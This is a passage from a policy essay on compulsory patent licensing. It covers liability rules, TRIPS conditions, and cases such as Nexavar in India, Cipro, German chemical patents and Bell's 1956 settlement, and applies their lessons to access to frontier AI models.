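AI Frontiers' commentary goes further and argues against keeping open models behind the best closed ones. It argues that a government should restrict release only on confident evidence of harm, because users would otherwise have to rent essential technology from a few companies. In August 2025, it claimed that even the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages. The American government evidently disagreed by June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models. The commentary acknowledges that developers may be unable to withdraw an open model, and it would accept independent testing before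 release.

Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. In such a tiered system, an expiry date could start a review instead of automatically making the model public. Approved researchers might get the weights first, and everyone else would get them only if the model passed. The developer should not run this review, because a company that wanted to keep its model secret would have a reason to call it dangerous.

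A safety review before release makes the length of the developer's control less certain. If the weights stay closed until someone proves them safe, the developer of a dangerous model may keep control of it indefinitely. If the weights are released unless the government proves them dangerous, a dangerous model could be released by mistake. That seems worse, since a regulator can repeat a review that was too cautious but cannot take back a release.

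### Ending exclusivity while keeping custody

An expiry date could end a developer's right to decide who uses a model but let the developer keep the weights. After three years, for example, OpenAI might have to sell GPT-4 access to all lawful customers, including competitors, on equal terms. It could still close criminals' accounts and could withdraw the model if researchers discovered a serious danger.

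Providing access to a hosted model after the expiry date would require continuing supervision, which an expired patent does not. Nobel and his co-authors warn that regulators would have to keep monitoring companies that supply computing power if those companies were subject to equal-treatment rules. A developer that was the only host could offer slow service or charge so much that few people used the model. The law could let several approved companies run copies, and competition might lower the price, but each additional copy would give thieves another target.

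Equal access would also leave open whether rivals could train on the model's answers. If they could, the public would get something closer to what it gets from an expired patent, because other companies could build competing products. But a rival could also distil the old model and publish the copy, which nobody could then recall. A law that relied on custody of the weights for safety would still have to limit distillation, or at least the publication of distilled weights.

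## How a compulsory licence works

A patent owner can normally refuse to license an invention, whatever the other side offers. Under a compulsory licence, the patent stays in force, but the state lets somebody else use the invention without the owner's consent. The owner receives a payment, and an official or a court sets the amount if the two sides cannot agree.

### Property rules and liability rules

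*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways the law can protect what belongs to someone. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it at a price the owner accepts, so the owner can refuse. Under a liability rule, others may take it without consent if they pay a price that a public body sets. The law can protect the same house in both ways. A neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell, but a government that needs the land for a road can take it and pay compensation.

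A patent usually works as a property rule, because its owner can ask a court to stop others from using the invention. Under a compulsory licence, it works as a liability rule for the licensee, who can use the invention without the owner's permission but must pay compensation. Everyone else still needs the owner's permission.

Calabresi and Melamed used an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres to show why a society might want liability rules. The 100,000 people of a town would each pay $100 to turn the tract into a park, or $10 million in total. Its 1,000 owners each value their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total, so both sides could gain from a sale. But each owner can guess that the town would pay more than $8,000 a plot, and may hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference. If enough of them do this, the total price rises above $10 million and the town gets no park. The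 town can avoid this if it can compel the owners to sell at a fixed price.

A pill that combines several patented drugs is a little like Guidacres, since its manufacturer needs permission from every patent owner. When one company holds all the patents on a drug, the government instead faces a single seller, which may earn more from a few patients at a high price than from many at a low one. This case better fits another of Calabresi and Melamed's reasons for using liability rules, which is that societies also use them to change who gains and who loses, because whoever sets the price can take this into account.

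The official may set the price too low. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a landowner who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. Nobody else can tell whether he is bluffing or loves the place. Under compulsory purchase, he gets what the land is worth "objectively" either way. A drug company probably has no such attachment to a drug, but an official valuing a new drug has no sales of identical drugs to compare it with.

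### The cabin in the storm

Taking something and paying for it can be justified morally, without appeal to economics. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977) described a hiker caught by an unexpected blizzard in the mountains. The hiker finds a locked cabin, boarded up for the winter, and breaks a window to get in. For three days he eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought it clear that the hiker was justified and that he owed the owner compensation.

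Feinberg argued that the hiker infringed the owner's property right, because he owes the owner compensation. One might object that a complete statement of that right would contain an exception for emergencies, so the owner has no complaint. In that case, the hiker might feel sympathy for the owner or offer a gift, but he would owe nothing. Feinberg borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson, who said that we infringe a right whenever we act against it but violate it only when we also act wrongly. In her terms, the hiker infringed the owner's right without violating it.

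Someone who believes that inventors naturally own their inventions can therefore still accept compulsory licences. William Simonds, a nineteenth-century US Commissioner of Patents, took roughly this position. The legal scholar Srividhya Ragavan quotes him as calling the inventor's exclusive right "a correct thing in theory", but one that necessity limits. Simonds compared the right to other property, which governments take for public use if they pay for it.

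The objection that Feinberg rejected is more plausible to those who regard a patent as a bargain. The cabin's deeds contain no emergency exception, but many patent laws state in advance when the government may license others. The inventor's right therefore includes the exception from the start, and the payment is one of the terms of the grant. Both views require payment, but they may disagree about the amount. Compensation for an infringed right should make up the owner's loss, whereas payment under a bargain can be whatever amount the law set in advance.

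Feinberg's cabin example, which was not about patents, differs from the case of a patented drug in two important ways. The hiker used up the owner's food, whereas the owner of a copied drug loses only the sales it would otherwise have made. The hiker also broke in to save himself, but under a compulsory licence the copying is usually done by a rival company that may make a profit, more like someone who breaks into the cabin and charges stranded hikers for a bed. A state can address this second difference by limiting the price the licensee may charge.

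The cabin analogy also supports only licences that meet a serious need. High hotel prices in the valley would not justify breaking into the cabin. A government that licenses a patent for ordinary commercial or industrial reasons needs another argument, such as the terms of the patent bargain.

### The conditions in TRIPS

Article 31 of TRIPS sets the conditions under which a WTO member may let others use a patent without the owner's consent. The first is that the government must consider each case on its merits, so it cannot license every medicine patent in the country with one decree.

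The company that wants the licence must first have spent a reasonable time trying, without success, to get the owner's permission on reasonable commercial terms. A government may skip this step in a national emergency or another case of extreme urgency, or when the use is public and non-commercial, for instance when a health ministry supplies its own hospitals. It must still tell the owner, as soon as reasonably practicable in an emergency and promptly for public use.

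The licence may be no broader and last no longer than its purpose requires. A licence granted to treat one disease need not allow sales for treating another. Article 31 also lets governments license semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct.

The licence must also be non-exclusive. The owner can keep selling the product and can license other firms, so the licensee does not get a monopoly. The licensee may not sell the licence except together with the part of its business that uses it.

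Production must be "predominantly for the supply of the domestic market". A licensee can export some of what it makes, but it cannot produce mainly for export. This condition caused problems for countries without a pharmaceutical industry.

If the circumstances that led to the licence end and are unlikely to return, the patent owner can ask the government to withdraw it. If the government agrees, it has to protect the licensee's legitimate interests. Otherwise few firms would pay for a production line that might become useless as soon as an epidemic passed.

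The owner must receive "adequate remuneration", which has to suit the particular case and reflect the licence's economic value. TRIPS gives no percentage or method for measuring that value. Governments have chosen amounts between a token sum, which would hardly protect the owner, and all the profit the owner could have made as a monopolist. Requiring the full profit would make most licences pointless, because the licensee would have to charge the monopoly price to pay it.

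Finally, a court or another independent higher authority must be able to review the legality of the licence and the amount of the payment. TRIPS does not require the licensee to wait for the result, so a country can let production begin while the owner appeals.

Article 31 relaxes some of these conditions when a court or agency has found that the patent owner broke competition law. The licensee then does not have to negotiate first or sell mainly in the domestic market, and the government may consider the owner's conduct when it sets the payment. The article adds conditions when someone cannot use a later patent without infringing an earlier one. The later invention must be an important technical advance of considerable economic significance, and the owner of the earlier patent can demand a licence to use the later invention in return.

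### Why no emergency is needed

Article 31 lists procedures but does not specify the reasons for which a country may grant a licence. Many people still believe a country may grant one only in an emergency. In *The Most Common Misunderstanding about Compulsory Licensing*, the lawyer Ellen 't Hoen gives the example of a lobbyist for the American drug industry who wrote that countries may legally issue these licences in "certain instances, such as public health emergencies". The WTO fact sheet he cited calls the idea that an emergency is required "a common misunderstanding".

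A government does not need an emergency to issue a compulsory licence. The belief that it does probably comes from the rule on prior negotiation, which a government can skip in an emergency to make the procedure quicker. *TRIPS flexibilities*, by the campaign group Public Eye, adds that licences are not restricted to particular diseases or to poor countries.

WTO members confirmed this in November 2001 at a conference in Doha, Qatar. The WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) recognises that every member has "the freedom to determine the grounds upon which such licences are granted". It also lets each member decide what counts as a national emergency, and mentions HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria as crises that can qualify. A government can therefore use the quicker procedure for a slow epidemic as well as for a sudden disaster.

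The Declaration restated a power to license that Article 31 already contained. Members had a practical reason to restate it. According to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025), countries that first tried to use compulsory licences met "strident opposition from industry and rich countries". A health minister with a clear legal right to issue a licence might still have hesitated if she expected a trade dispute.

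### Countries without factories

A country with no drug manufacturers gains little from a licence to make a drug. It could ask a foreign company to make the drug. But if the drug was also patented in that company's country, the company would need a licence there too, and Article 31 would require it to sell mainly in its own country. The Doha Declaration acknowledged the problem in 2001 and told WTO members to find a solution.

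The WTO's General Council suspended the export limit for such cases on 30 August 2003. In December 2005 it adopted a permanent amendment, Article 31*bis*, which came into force on 23 January 2017, according to the Knowledge Portal on Innovation and Access to Medicines. Under the amendment, a sale takes several steps:

1. The importing country tells the WTO which medicine it needs and how much. Unless it is one of the least-developed countries, it must also show that it cannot make enough of the medicine itself.
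2. If the medicine is patented there, the importing country grants its own compulsory licence or states that it intends to.
3. The exporting country grants a licence for that quantity only, and the manufacturer must export all of it.
4. The manufacturer marks the medicine as made under the system. It must also give it special packaging, colour or shape if this is practical and does not much affect the price.
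5. Before shipping, the manufacturer posts the quantities and the distinguishing features on a website.
6. The patent owner receives remuneration once, in the exporting country, based on what the medicine is worth to the importing country.

The marking and publicity are meant to stop traders from buying cheap medicine intended for a poor country and reselling it in a rich one. The WTO does not have to approve the notifications. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States, the European Union's members and several other rich countries have said they will not use the system to import medicine.

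Rwanda was the first country to import medicine this way. Canada had passed a law in 2004 that allowed exports under the WTO's temporary rules, and the Canadian company Apotex developed a pill combining three HIV drugs, zidovudine, lamivudine and nevirapine. Several companies held the Canadian patents. In July 2007 Rwanda notified the WTO that it planned to import 260,000 packs of the pill. As a least-developed country, it did not need to prove that it lacked the factories to make the drug. Canada's Commissioner of Patents granted Apotex a licence that September for about 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year at two tablets a day. Apotex sent the first shipment in September 2008 and the second a year later, at about 20 US cents a tablet.

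The compulsory licence let Apotex supply Rwanda with medicine without the patent owners' consent. But the first delivery came more than four years after Canada passed the law, and Apotex said it would not go through the process again unless Canada simplified it. Part of the delay was unrelated to the WTO, because Apotex, like any manufacturer, had to develop the pill, get it approved and win a Rwandan contract.

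Igbokwe and Tosato (2023) conclude that export licences have failed, and they propose changes to TRIPS. Under the existing rules, they see joint purchasing by several countries as the only effective way to use the system. In the Rwandan case, a manufacturer went through the whole procedure for one modest order, and a larger joint order would have spread the fixed costs over more tablets. TRIPS already partly accommodates this by letting medicines made or imported under a licence circulate within certain regional trade groups if at least half of their members are least-developed countries.

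In June 2022 WTO members also relaxed the export rules for COVID-19 vaccines. Santos Rutschman (2022), in *Ministerial Decision on the Trips Agreement (WTO)*, describes the decision as much narrower than the waiver India and South Africa had requested.

### Patents that the owner does not use

Compulsory licences are older than the WTO. The Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty on patents and trademarks since revised several times, lets its members grant compulsory licences to prevent abuses of a patent, such as failure to work the invention (put it into practice, for instance by manufacturing it). Governments feared that a foreign company would take out a local patent, then neither manufacture the invention in the country nor let anyone else do so.

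Under the Convention, nobody may apply for a compulsory licence for failure to work a patent until three years after the patent was granted or four years after the patent application was filed, whichever is later. The owner can defeat a licence application by giving legitimate reasons for the delay in working the patent. A country may cancel a patent for abuse only if compulsory licences would not have been enough to prevent the abuse, and not until two years after it granted the first licence.

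American patent law has no general requirement of this kind. Leaderman (2019), in *Overcoming Non-Cooperation*, writes that a US patent owner may leave an invention unused and stop everyone else from using it, which he calls a "privilege of waste". He also points to exceptions, such as statutes on nuclear energy and clean air that can require a patent owner to share an invention.

Lawyers disagree about whether importing a patented product counts as working the patent. The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS) obliges members to follow the main articles of the Paris Convention, including the one on failure to work a patent. But Article 27 of TRIPS requires patent rights to be available without discrimination as to "whether products are imported or locally produced". Some lawyers read this as barring countries from penalising an owner for importing,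 while others think the Convention's rule survives and a country may still insist on local production. The United States challenged a Brazilian local-production requirement at the WTO in 2000 but withdrew the complaint the next year, before a panel could rule.

### Bayer's cancer drug in India

India granted a compulsory licence in 2012 for Nexavar, Bayer's brand of the drug sorafenib, which slows advanced kidney and liver cancer. Bayer had held an Indian patent since March 2008 and charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment. Natco, an Indian maker of generic drugs, asked Bayer for a voluntary licence in December 2010, and Bayer refused. In July 2011, after the required three years had passed, Natco applied to the Controller of Patents for a compulsory licence.

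Indian law lets the Controller grant a licence on any of three grounds, and he found that Natco had proved all of them:

- **The public's reasonable requirements.** Bayer supplied only about 2 per cent of the patients who needed the drug. It argued that another Indian company, Cipla, was selling a copy for about 30,000 rupees a month, so more patients had access to the drug than its own sales suggested. The Controller would not count those sales, because Bayer was suing Cipla to stop them.
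- **An affordable price.** Bayer said that a reasonable price had to reflect the cost of research, including research on drugs that failed. The Controller asked mainly what patients could afford.
- **Working in India.** Bayer imported the drug and did not make it in India, which the Controller held was not enough.

None of these grounds required an emergency, and the Controller did not declare one. The terms of the licence followed Article 31 closely. Natco could sell the drug only in India and only for kidney and liver cancer, and it could not transfer the licence. Bayer could continue to compete. The licence ran until the patent expired. Natco could charge no more than 8,880 rupees for a month's treatment, about 97 per cent less than Bayer charged, and had to give the drug free to at least 600 patients a year who could not pay.

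The Controller set Bayer's royalty at 6 per cent of Natco's net sales, the top of a range that the United Nations Development Programme had suggested. An appeal board raised it to 7 per cent in 2013. The table shows Bayer's royalty per patient, assuming that Natco charged the maximum price and that all of it counted as net sales.

| | Bayer's own sales | Natco's sales at 6% | Natco's sales at 7% |
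|---|---|---|---|
| Patient pays per month | 280,000 rupees | 8,880 rupees | 8,880 rupees |
| Bayer receives per month | 280,000 rupees, before costs | 533 rupees | 622 rupees |
| Bayer receives per year | 3.36 million rupees, before costs | 6,394 rupees | 7,459 rupees |

Bayer needed royalties from about 450 of Natco's patients to replace the revenue from one patient who switched. If Bayer had supplied 2 per cent of the patients who needed the drug, 50 patients needed it for each one Bayer served. Even if all 50 bought Natco's version, Bayer would receive about 31,000 rupees a month in royalties, a ninth of what one patient had paid before. Bayer would save the cost of making the tablets, but Natco's price suggests that this was small.

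The 7 per cent royalty therefore paid Bayer for the use of its invention, but could not compensate it for all its lost sales if its existing customers left. A defender of the licence can answer that most of Natco's patients would never have paid 280,000 rupees, so Bayer lost nothing when they bought the cheaper drug. Someone applying Feinberg's standard would want to treat the other patients separately, because Bayer lost the sales it would have made to them. A royalty on all sales does not distinguish between the two groups.

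Bayer's appeals failed. The appeal board disagreed with the Controller about imports, holding that a company could sometimes work a patent by importing the product, but it found that Bayer had not shown why it needed to do so. The Bombay High Court took a similar view and upheld the licence in 2014, and India's Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. Bayer would probably have lost even if imports had counted, because the other two grounds were enough.

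### Use by the US government

The United States has its own liability rule for patents, section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code. The federal government may use any patented invention, or have a contractor make it, without asking the owner. The owner cannot get a court order to stop the work. It can sue only the government, not the contractor, for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the US Court of Federal Claims. Congress passed the law in 1910 and extended it to contractors in 1918, when patent disputes threatened to hold up war supplies.

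This is quicker than the Indian procedure, in which Natco had to negotiate, apply and prove its grounds before it could sell the drug. A US agency can place an order and leave the patent owner's compensation to a later lawsuit. The law covers only use by or for the government, so a generic company could not rely on it to supply ordinary pharmacies on its own account. The government has used it to buy medicines. Around 1960, for example, the US military bought the antibiotic tetracycline from an Italian company that charged much less than the American patent owner.

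### Cipro and the threat of a licence

A government may be able to get a lower price without using such a power. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, and the government wanted a large stock of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Bayer sold it as Cipro and held the US patent until the end of 2003. Senator Charles Schumer urged the government to buy from generic manufacturers under section 1498. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, at first said he lacked the authority to override the patent, but then threatened to ask Congress to let him buy generic versions if Bayer did not lower its price.

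On 24 October Bayer agreed to sell the government 100 million tablets for 95 cents each, down from $1.77. The government saved $82 million and never had to license the patent or pay a court-ordered royalty. Canada went further and ordered about a million tablets from Apotex while Bayer's patent was still in force. It dropped the plan after Bayer protested and promised to supply the drug itself.

A liability rule can change a negotiation because the owner compares the buyer's offer with what it would receive if the buyer took the invention anyway. Bayer risked losing the order if it refused 95 cents a tablet. That threat was believable because several generic manufacturers said they could make the drug, and they did not need Bayer's help to do it. The size of the purchase and the publicity probably also contributed to the discount.

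## What compulsory licensing has done to invention and to access

Brazil granted a compulsory licence for efavirenz in 2007. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, quote Merck's response that the licence was an "expropriation of intellectual property" and would hurt patients who needed new treatments. Drug companies argue that they will spend less on the next drug if they expect to lose control of it. But other inventors may invent more once they can build on a patented product, and a patent owner that faces new competitors may do more research to stay ahead of them. Economists have tried to measure which effect is larger by studying what happened after governments overrode patents.

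### German chemical patents in American hands

Before the First World War, German firms dominated the American market for synthetic chemicals such as dyes. They received 70 per cent of the US patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents for war production, and in 1918 the government confiscated the patents. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms non-exclusively and below market rates.

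Moser and Voena traced 727 of the licensed patents and sorted American chemistry into the US Patent Office's narrow categories, one of which covers a single type of pigment for coatings. Of 7,248 categories, 336 contained at least one patent that an American firm had licensed, and the rest served as the comparison group. New tariffs and better scientific training helped American chemists in both groups, so a larger increase in the licensed categories probably had another cause.

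After 1918, American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in a licensed category than the change in other categories would predict, an increase of roughly a quarter over the average category's 0.62 a year. Most other versions of the calculation gave increases of between 8 and 40 per cent, and Moser and Voena settle on about 20 per cent. The lowest figure comes from a version that leaves out the secondary categories to which the Patent Office also assigns patents, and it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

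The main weakness is that American firms chose which patents to license. If they picked the fields where demand was growing fastest, invention there would have increased anyway. Moser and Voena tested this by looking at French inventors, who had also lagged behind the Germans but could not use the American licences. French patents did not increase in the licensed categories. The American firms also seem to have picked fields where they were behind. Americans had held only half of the earlier patents in the categories where firms took licences, compared with 85 per cent across all categories where licences were available.

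Patent applications rose most from about 1929, six to nine years after the Chemical Foundation granted most of the licences. American firms had the right to make German products but lacked the know-how. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left could work out how to make the 63 drugs the company was supposed to sell. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia detailed the temperatures and pressures but not the catalysts, and American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce the process. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug by following the German patent.

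Du Pont's records suggest that American firms learned to invent by making the licensed products. Each additional licence Du Pont held was associated with about four times as many extra Du Pont patents as a licence held by another firm in the same field. This is only suggestive, because Du Pont may have chosen licences that suited research it already planned. The episode also involved an industry catching up with a foreign leader, and firms that already know as much as the patent owner have less to learn from a licence.

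### How the German owners responded

Merck's objection concerns the company whose patent the state overrides, so American gains would not answer it. In *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017) associate the American licences with a 30 per cent increase in invention by the German firms that owned the patents.

An earlier version, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, compares whole fields of chemistry and shows how such an estimate works. In the 101 fields where American firms had taken licences, German inventors applied for an average of 10.77 German patents a year until 1918 and 16.49 afterwards. In the 111 other fields, the average rose from 5.05 to 5.54. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the extra growth in the licensed fields:

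(16.49 − 10.77) − (5.54 − 5.05) = 5.23 patents a year

That is almost half of the earlier average, but scientific advances or demand may have increased patenting in the licensed fields in every country. The economists adjusted for this using foreigners' patents in the same fields. After the adjustment, the increase was about three patents a year, or 28 per cent.

Some of the patents may have been of little use except to obstruct rivals. German patent owners had to pay a fee that rose each year, so they tended to drop patents that were not worth the money. The economists repeated the calculation with patents that owners had kept for at least five years, and found a 17 per cent increase in their number.

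Baten and colleagues think competition explains the result. American firms had become a threat, and new German firms entered the same fields. After 1918, firms that had never patented in a licensed field before obtained 39 per cent of the German-owned patents there. Patenting also seemed to grow most in fields that a few firms had previously dominated, though these estimates are very imprecise.

The German firms still had good reason to do research after the confiscation, because they had lost only one foreign market for a few years. The American government took their US patents, but they kept their German ones and could still exclude competitors at home. They also soon returned to the United States, and German inventors obtained 353 US patents in chemistry in 1930, compared with 259 in 1911.

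The size of the firms' response is also uncertain. The working paper estimated it at 91 per cent for the whole period, but 35 per cent if the count stops in 1924, before the largest German chemical companies combined to form IG Farben. The published figure of 30 per cent is close to the lower estimate. In azo dyes, the field with the most licences, German patents fell from about 29 a year to 24. Baten and colleagues attribute this to excess capacity left by the war in dyes and explosives. If they are right, their method understates the benefit of licensing.

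### Bell's patents after 1956

In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, the telephone monopoly run by AT&T, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. The government wanted to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made the equipment. The Department of Defense relied on Bell's research laboratories and lobbied against a break-up. Under a settlement reached in January 1956, Bell had to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force.

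*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that compulsory licensing of Bell's patents under a 1956 antitrust settlement led to a lasting increase in invention, but only outside telecommunications. The paper measured invention by citations to Bell's patents, because a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. It compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and field that had as many citations before the lawsuit.

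Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found in a 2017 working paper that other companies cited Bell's patents 17 per cent more often from 1955 to 1960 than they would have without the settlement. Citations rose by 32 per cent among young, small firms and individual inventors, and by only 6 per cent among everyone else. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and the equipment maker ITT already shared patents with Bell, so the settlement gave them nothing new, and their citations did not increase. This makes it unlikely that citations rose elsewhere only because Bell's patents happened to cover fields that were about to grow. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started".

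About 42 per cent of Bell's patents had their main use in telephone equipment. A rival could now use these patents to make a telephone but could hardly sell it, because Bell's local telephone companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. In other industries Bell did not control the customers, so a new firm with a good product could find buyers. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that access to a technology does little for competition when the owner also controls the market for the product.

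Bell itself kept investing in research. AT&T's research spending stayed at about 0.5 per cent of its revenue from 1949 to 1960, and the staff of Bell's laboratories grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960. Bell built slightly less on its own earlier patents and directed more of its research to telephones. But regulators let Bell earn a set return on its investments, so its income depended much less on patents than a drug company's does. Investors also seem to have thought the settlement was lenient. AT&T's shares outperformed those of other large companies by about 11 per cent in early 1954, around the time that its managers met the Attorney General to discuss a settlement.

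The study's main weakness is that the settlement both freed the patents and assured young electronics firms that Bell would never enter their markets. Watzinger and colleagues treat this ban on entry as harmless to the comparison because Bell was not active in those industries before. But Bell could have entered them, and that possibility might have held small firms back. The patents in the main comparison also had only about four years left on average, so Bell had already received most of their benefit.

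### Companies under licensing orders and patents that courts void

Many other American companies have had to license their patents to settle antitrust cases. In *The Economic Effects of Compulsory Patent Licensing* (1977), Frederic Scherer compared research spending at several hundred companies, some of which had to license their patents in this way. Those companies did not spend a smaller share of their sales on research than similar companies that were under no such obligation. However, antitrust authorities tend to pursue large, successful companies, which may do more research for other reasons.

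Colleen Chien's *Cheap Drugs at What Price to Innovation?* (2003) looked specifically at drugs, comparing companies' patenting and other research activity before and after six compulsory licences of the 1980s and 1990s. It found no uniform decline, though six cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Chien thought a licence was most likely to discourage research if the company could predict it and the affected market was important to its profits.

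When a court declares a patent invalid, anyone may use the invention without paying. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman (2015) studied such rulings in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*. They could compare patents that differed mainly in which judges heard the case, because the US appeals court for patent cases assigns judges at random and some judges void patents more readily than others. Later inventors cited a patent about 50 per cent more often if the court had voided it. The increase came from small firms building on large firms' patents in computers, electronics and medical instruments. Galasso and Schankerman found no such increase for drugs or chemicals.

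Watzinger and colleagues point out that the patents companies fight over in court are unusually important, which may explain why this effect is so much larger than the one they found for Bell. They also cite a study of gene patents by Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams that found no effect on later research. Patents evidently obstruct later inventors in some fields but hardly at all in others.

These court cases are better evidence about later inventors than about patent owners. In a separate study, Galasso and Schankerman found that large companies generally kept developing an invention after losing the patent on it, except when it lay outside their main business. But a company whose patent is ruled invalid does not learn from the ruling that the government may license its valid patents.

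### Cheaper drugs and later launches

Compulsory licences benefit patients mainly by lowering prices. Natco's version of Nexavar cost about 97 per cent less than Bayer's. Brazil had been paying Merck $1.59 for each efavirenz tablet, and after granting its licence it imported Indian tablets for about 45 cents each. A Brazilian state laboratory was meant to take over production, but it did not deliver its own tablets until 2009.

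Patients also benefit from a choice between versions of a drug. Moser and Voena cite a study of antibiotics in India by Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia, which estimated how much consumers would lose if foreign patents removed local versions from the market. The estimated loss was much smaller under policies that kept several versions on sale, as compulsory licensing can.

A low price doesn't help patients if the drug is never sold in their country. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman (2016), examined when companies launched 642 new drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Companies launched sooner in countries with longer and broader patent protection, and later in countries that controlled prices. This is the best evidence for Merck's position because it shows companies responding to rules they knew in advance.

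But the study measured the general strength of patent law and did not test compulsory licences. A drug company may see little difference between a country that grants one licence in ten years and one that grants none. Countries with strong patents also tend to be richer and to have faster regulators. The economists adjusted for these differences, but no such adjustment is complete. A drug that arrives early at a price few people can pay may also reach fewer patients over ten years than one that arrives two years later at a tenth of the price.

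### An override that companies expect

German and American companies after 1918 were responding to an event that almost nobody expected to be repeated. Baten and colleagues warn that firms may invest less if they expect repeated compulsory licensing. They conclude that licensing can promote invention only "if governments can credibly commit to using it only in exceptional cases".

A commitment not to license future drugs is hard to keep, because a government has the same reason to license each new drug once it exists. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used patents as an example of this problem, which they called inconsistency over time. The policy that looks best after an invention differs from the policy that would have encouraged it.

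Bell's conduct before the settlement shows how a company can respond when it expects to lose some control of its patents. Under the settlement, patents that the Patent Office published before late January 1956 would be free to all, while Bell could charge reasonable royalties for later ones. Starting in the first half of 1955, Bell's pending applications took longer than other companies', apparently because Bell was delaying them. Bell had already made these inventions, so the delay affected only the timing of the patents.

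Canada came closer to routine licensing. From 1969 it let firms import patented drugs under compulsory licences, usually for a royalty of 4 per cent, and it granted several hundred before Parliament ended the system in 1993. Companies went on developing new drugs throughout this period, but Canada was too small a market for its rules to affect their plans much.

### Expected overrides and the cost of an AI model

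The expectation of an override can be added to the earlier calculation of what a model is worth. Suppose that the government overrides the developer's control at an average rate of *h* times a year, and that the model earns the developer nothing afterwards. The risk works like a faster decline in profit, so *h* joins the discount rate *r* and the rate of decline *d*. For a model with a starting profit of *P* a year:

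expected value = P / (r + d + h)

In the earlier example, where *r* was 5 per cent and *d* was 1, a model with a starting profit of $100 million was worth about $95 million. If *h* is 0.25, which means a 22 per cent chance of an override within the first year, the value falls to $77 million. A developer that had to spend $80 million on training would no longer train the model. It would go ahead if it were paid a fifth of the profit it would otherwise have made after the override, because the expected value would then be about $81 million, just enough to cover the training cost.

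The same risk reduces the value of a drug with a steady profit by more. A 20-year patent that earns $100 million a year is worth about $1.26 billion without the risk and $330 million with it. The drug company loses almost three-quarters of the patent's value, while the AI developer loses only about a fifth of its model's value, because the model earns most of its money before an override is likely.

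That comparison makes the developer's position look better than it is, because it assumes that an override is equally likely at any time. A government would most want a model while no other was as good, which is also when the model earns the most. If the order came on the day of release, the developer would have only its remuneration to cover the cost of training. The patent owners in the historical studies had usually had years to earn back their research costs, so their willingness to keep inventing is weak evidence that a developer would pay for a model it might lose in the first month.

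A government would also find it difficult to keep compulsory licensing of leading AI models rare, because the lead changes hands so often. The best model in spring would be outdated by autumn, so a government that wanted the public to have the best one would have to order another licence. Developers would soon plan for repeated orders. An order that responded to a rare emergency, such as an epidemic, would give them less reason to expect another.

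The findings about later inventors may apply more directly to AI. Freed patents helped small firms most in electronics and computers, and small AI companies might make similar use of a leading model. But if a company had to rent computing power from the developer's business partners, it could face the same problem as the telephone makers who could use Bell's patents but couldn't reach customers. American chemists needed six to nine years to make full use of the German patents, and any present AI model would be obsolete by then. Permission to use a developer's methods would raise the same problem of missing know-how that the chemists faced, though a copy of the weights would not.

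The evidence on late drug launches suggests that a developer could keep its best model out of a country that was likely to compel access, as some drug companies seem to have done with medicines where patents were weak. A developer could even withhold the model from every country and still benefit by using it to write its own software and help train the next model, whereas a drug company earns nothing from a medicine it never sells.

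## The dispute over waiving patents on COVID-19 vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, India and South Africa asked the WTO for a waiver, a decision by its members to temporarily suspend treaty obligations. The waiver would have let any country set aside intellectual property in COVID-19 products without granting a compulsory licence for each patent. WTO members took 20 months to agree on a much narrower measure.

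### From the proposal to the decision

India and South Africa submitted their proposal on 2 October 2020, two months before Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. They argued that compulsory licences were too complicated for such a large health crisis, and that many developing countries had no working procedure for granting them. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, said in its statement *TRIPS Waiver* (2022) that 65 members eventually co-sponsored the proposal and more than 100 supported it.

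The European Union, Britain, Switzerland and the United States opposed the proposal. The WTO normally acts by consensus, so any member present can block a decision by formally objecting, and the proposal made little progress for seven months. On 5 May 2021 Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, announced that the Biden administration would support a waiver for vaccines. She promised only to negotiate a text and did not mention tests or treatments. The European Commission still preferred to ease the rules on compulsory licences, and Germany remained opposed to any waiver.

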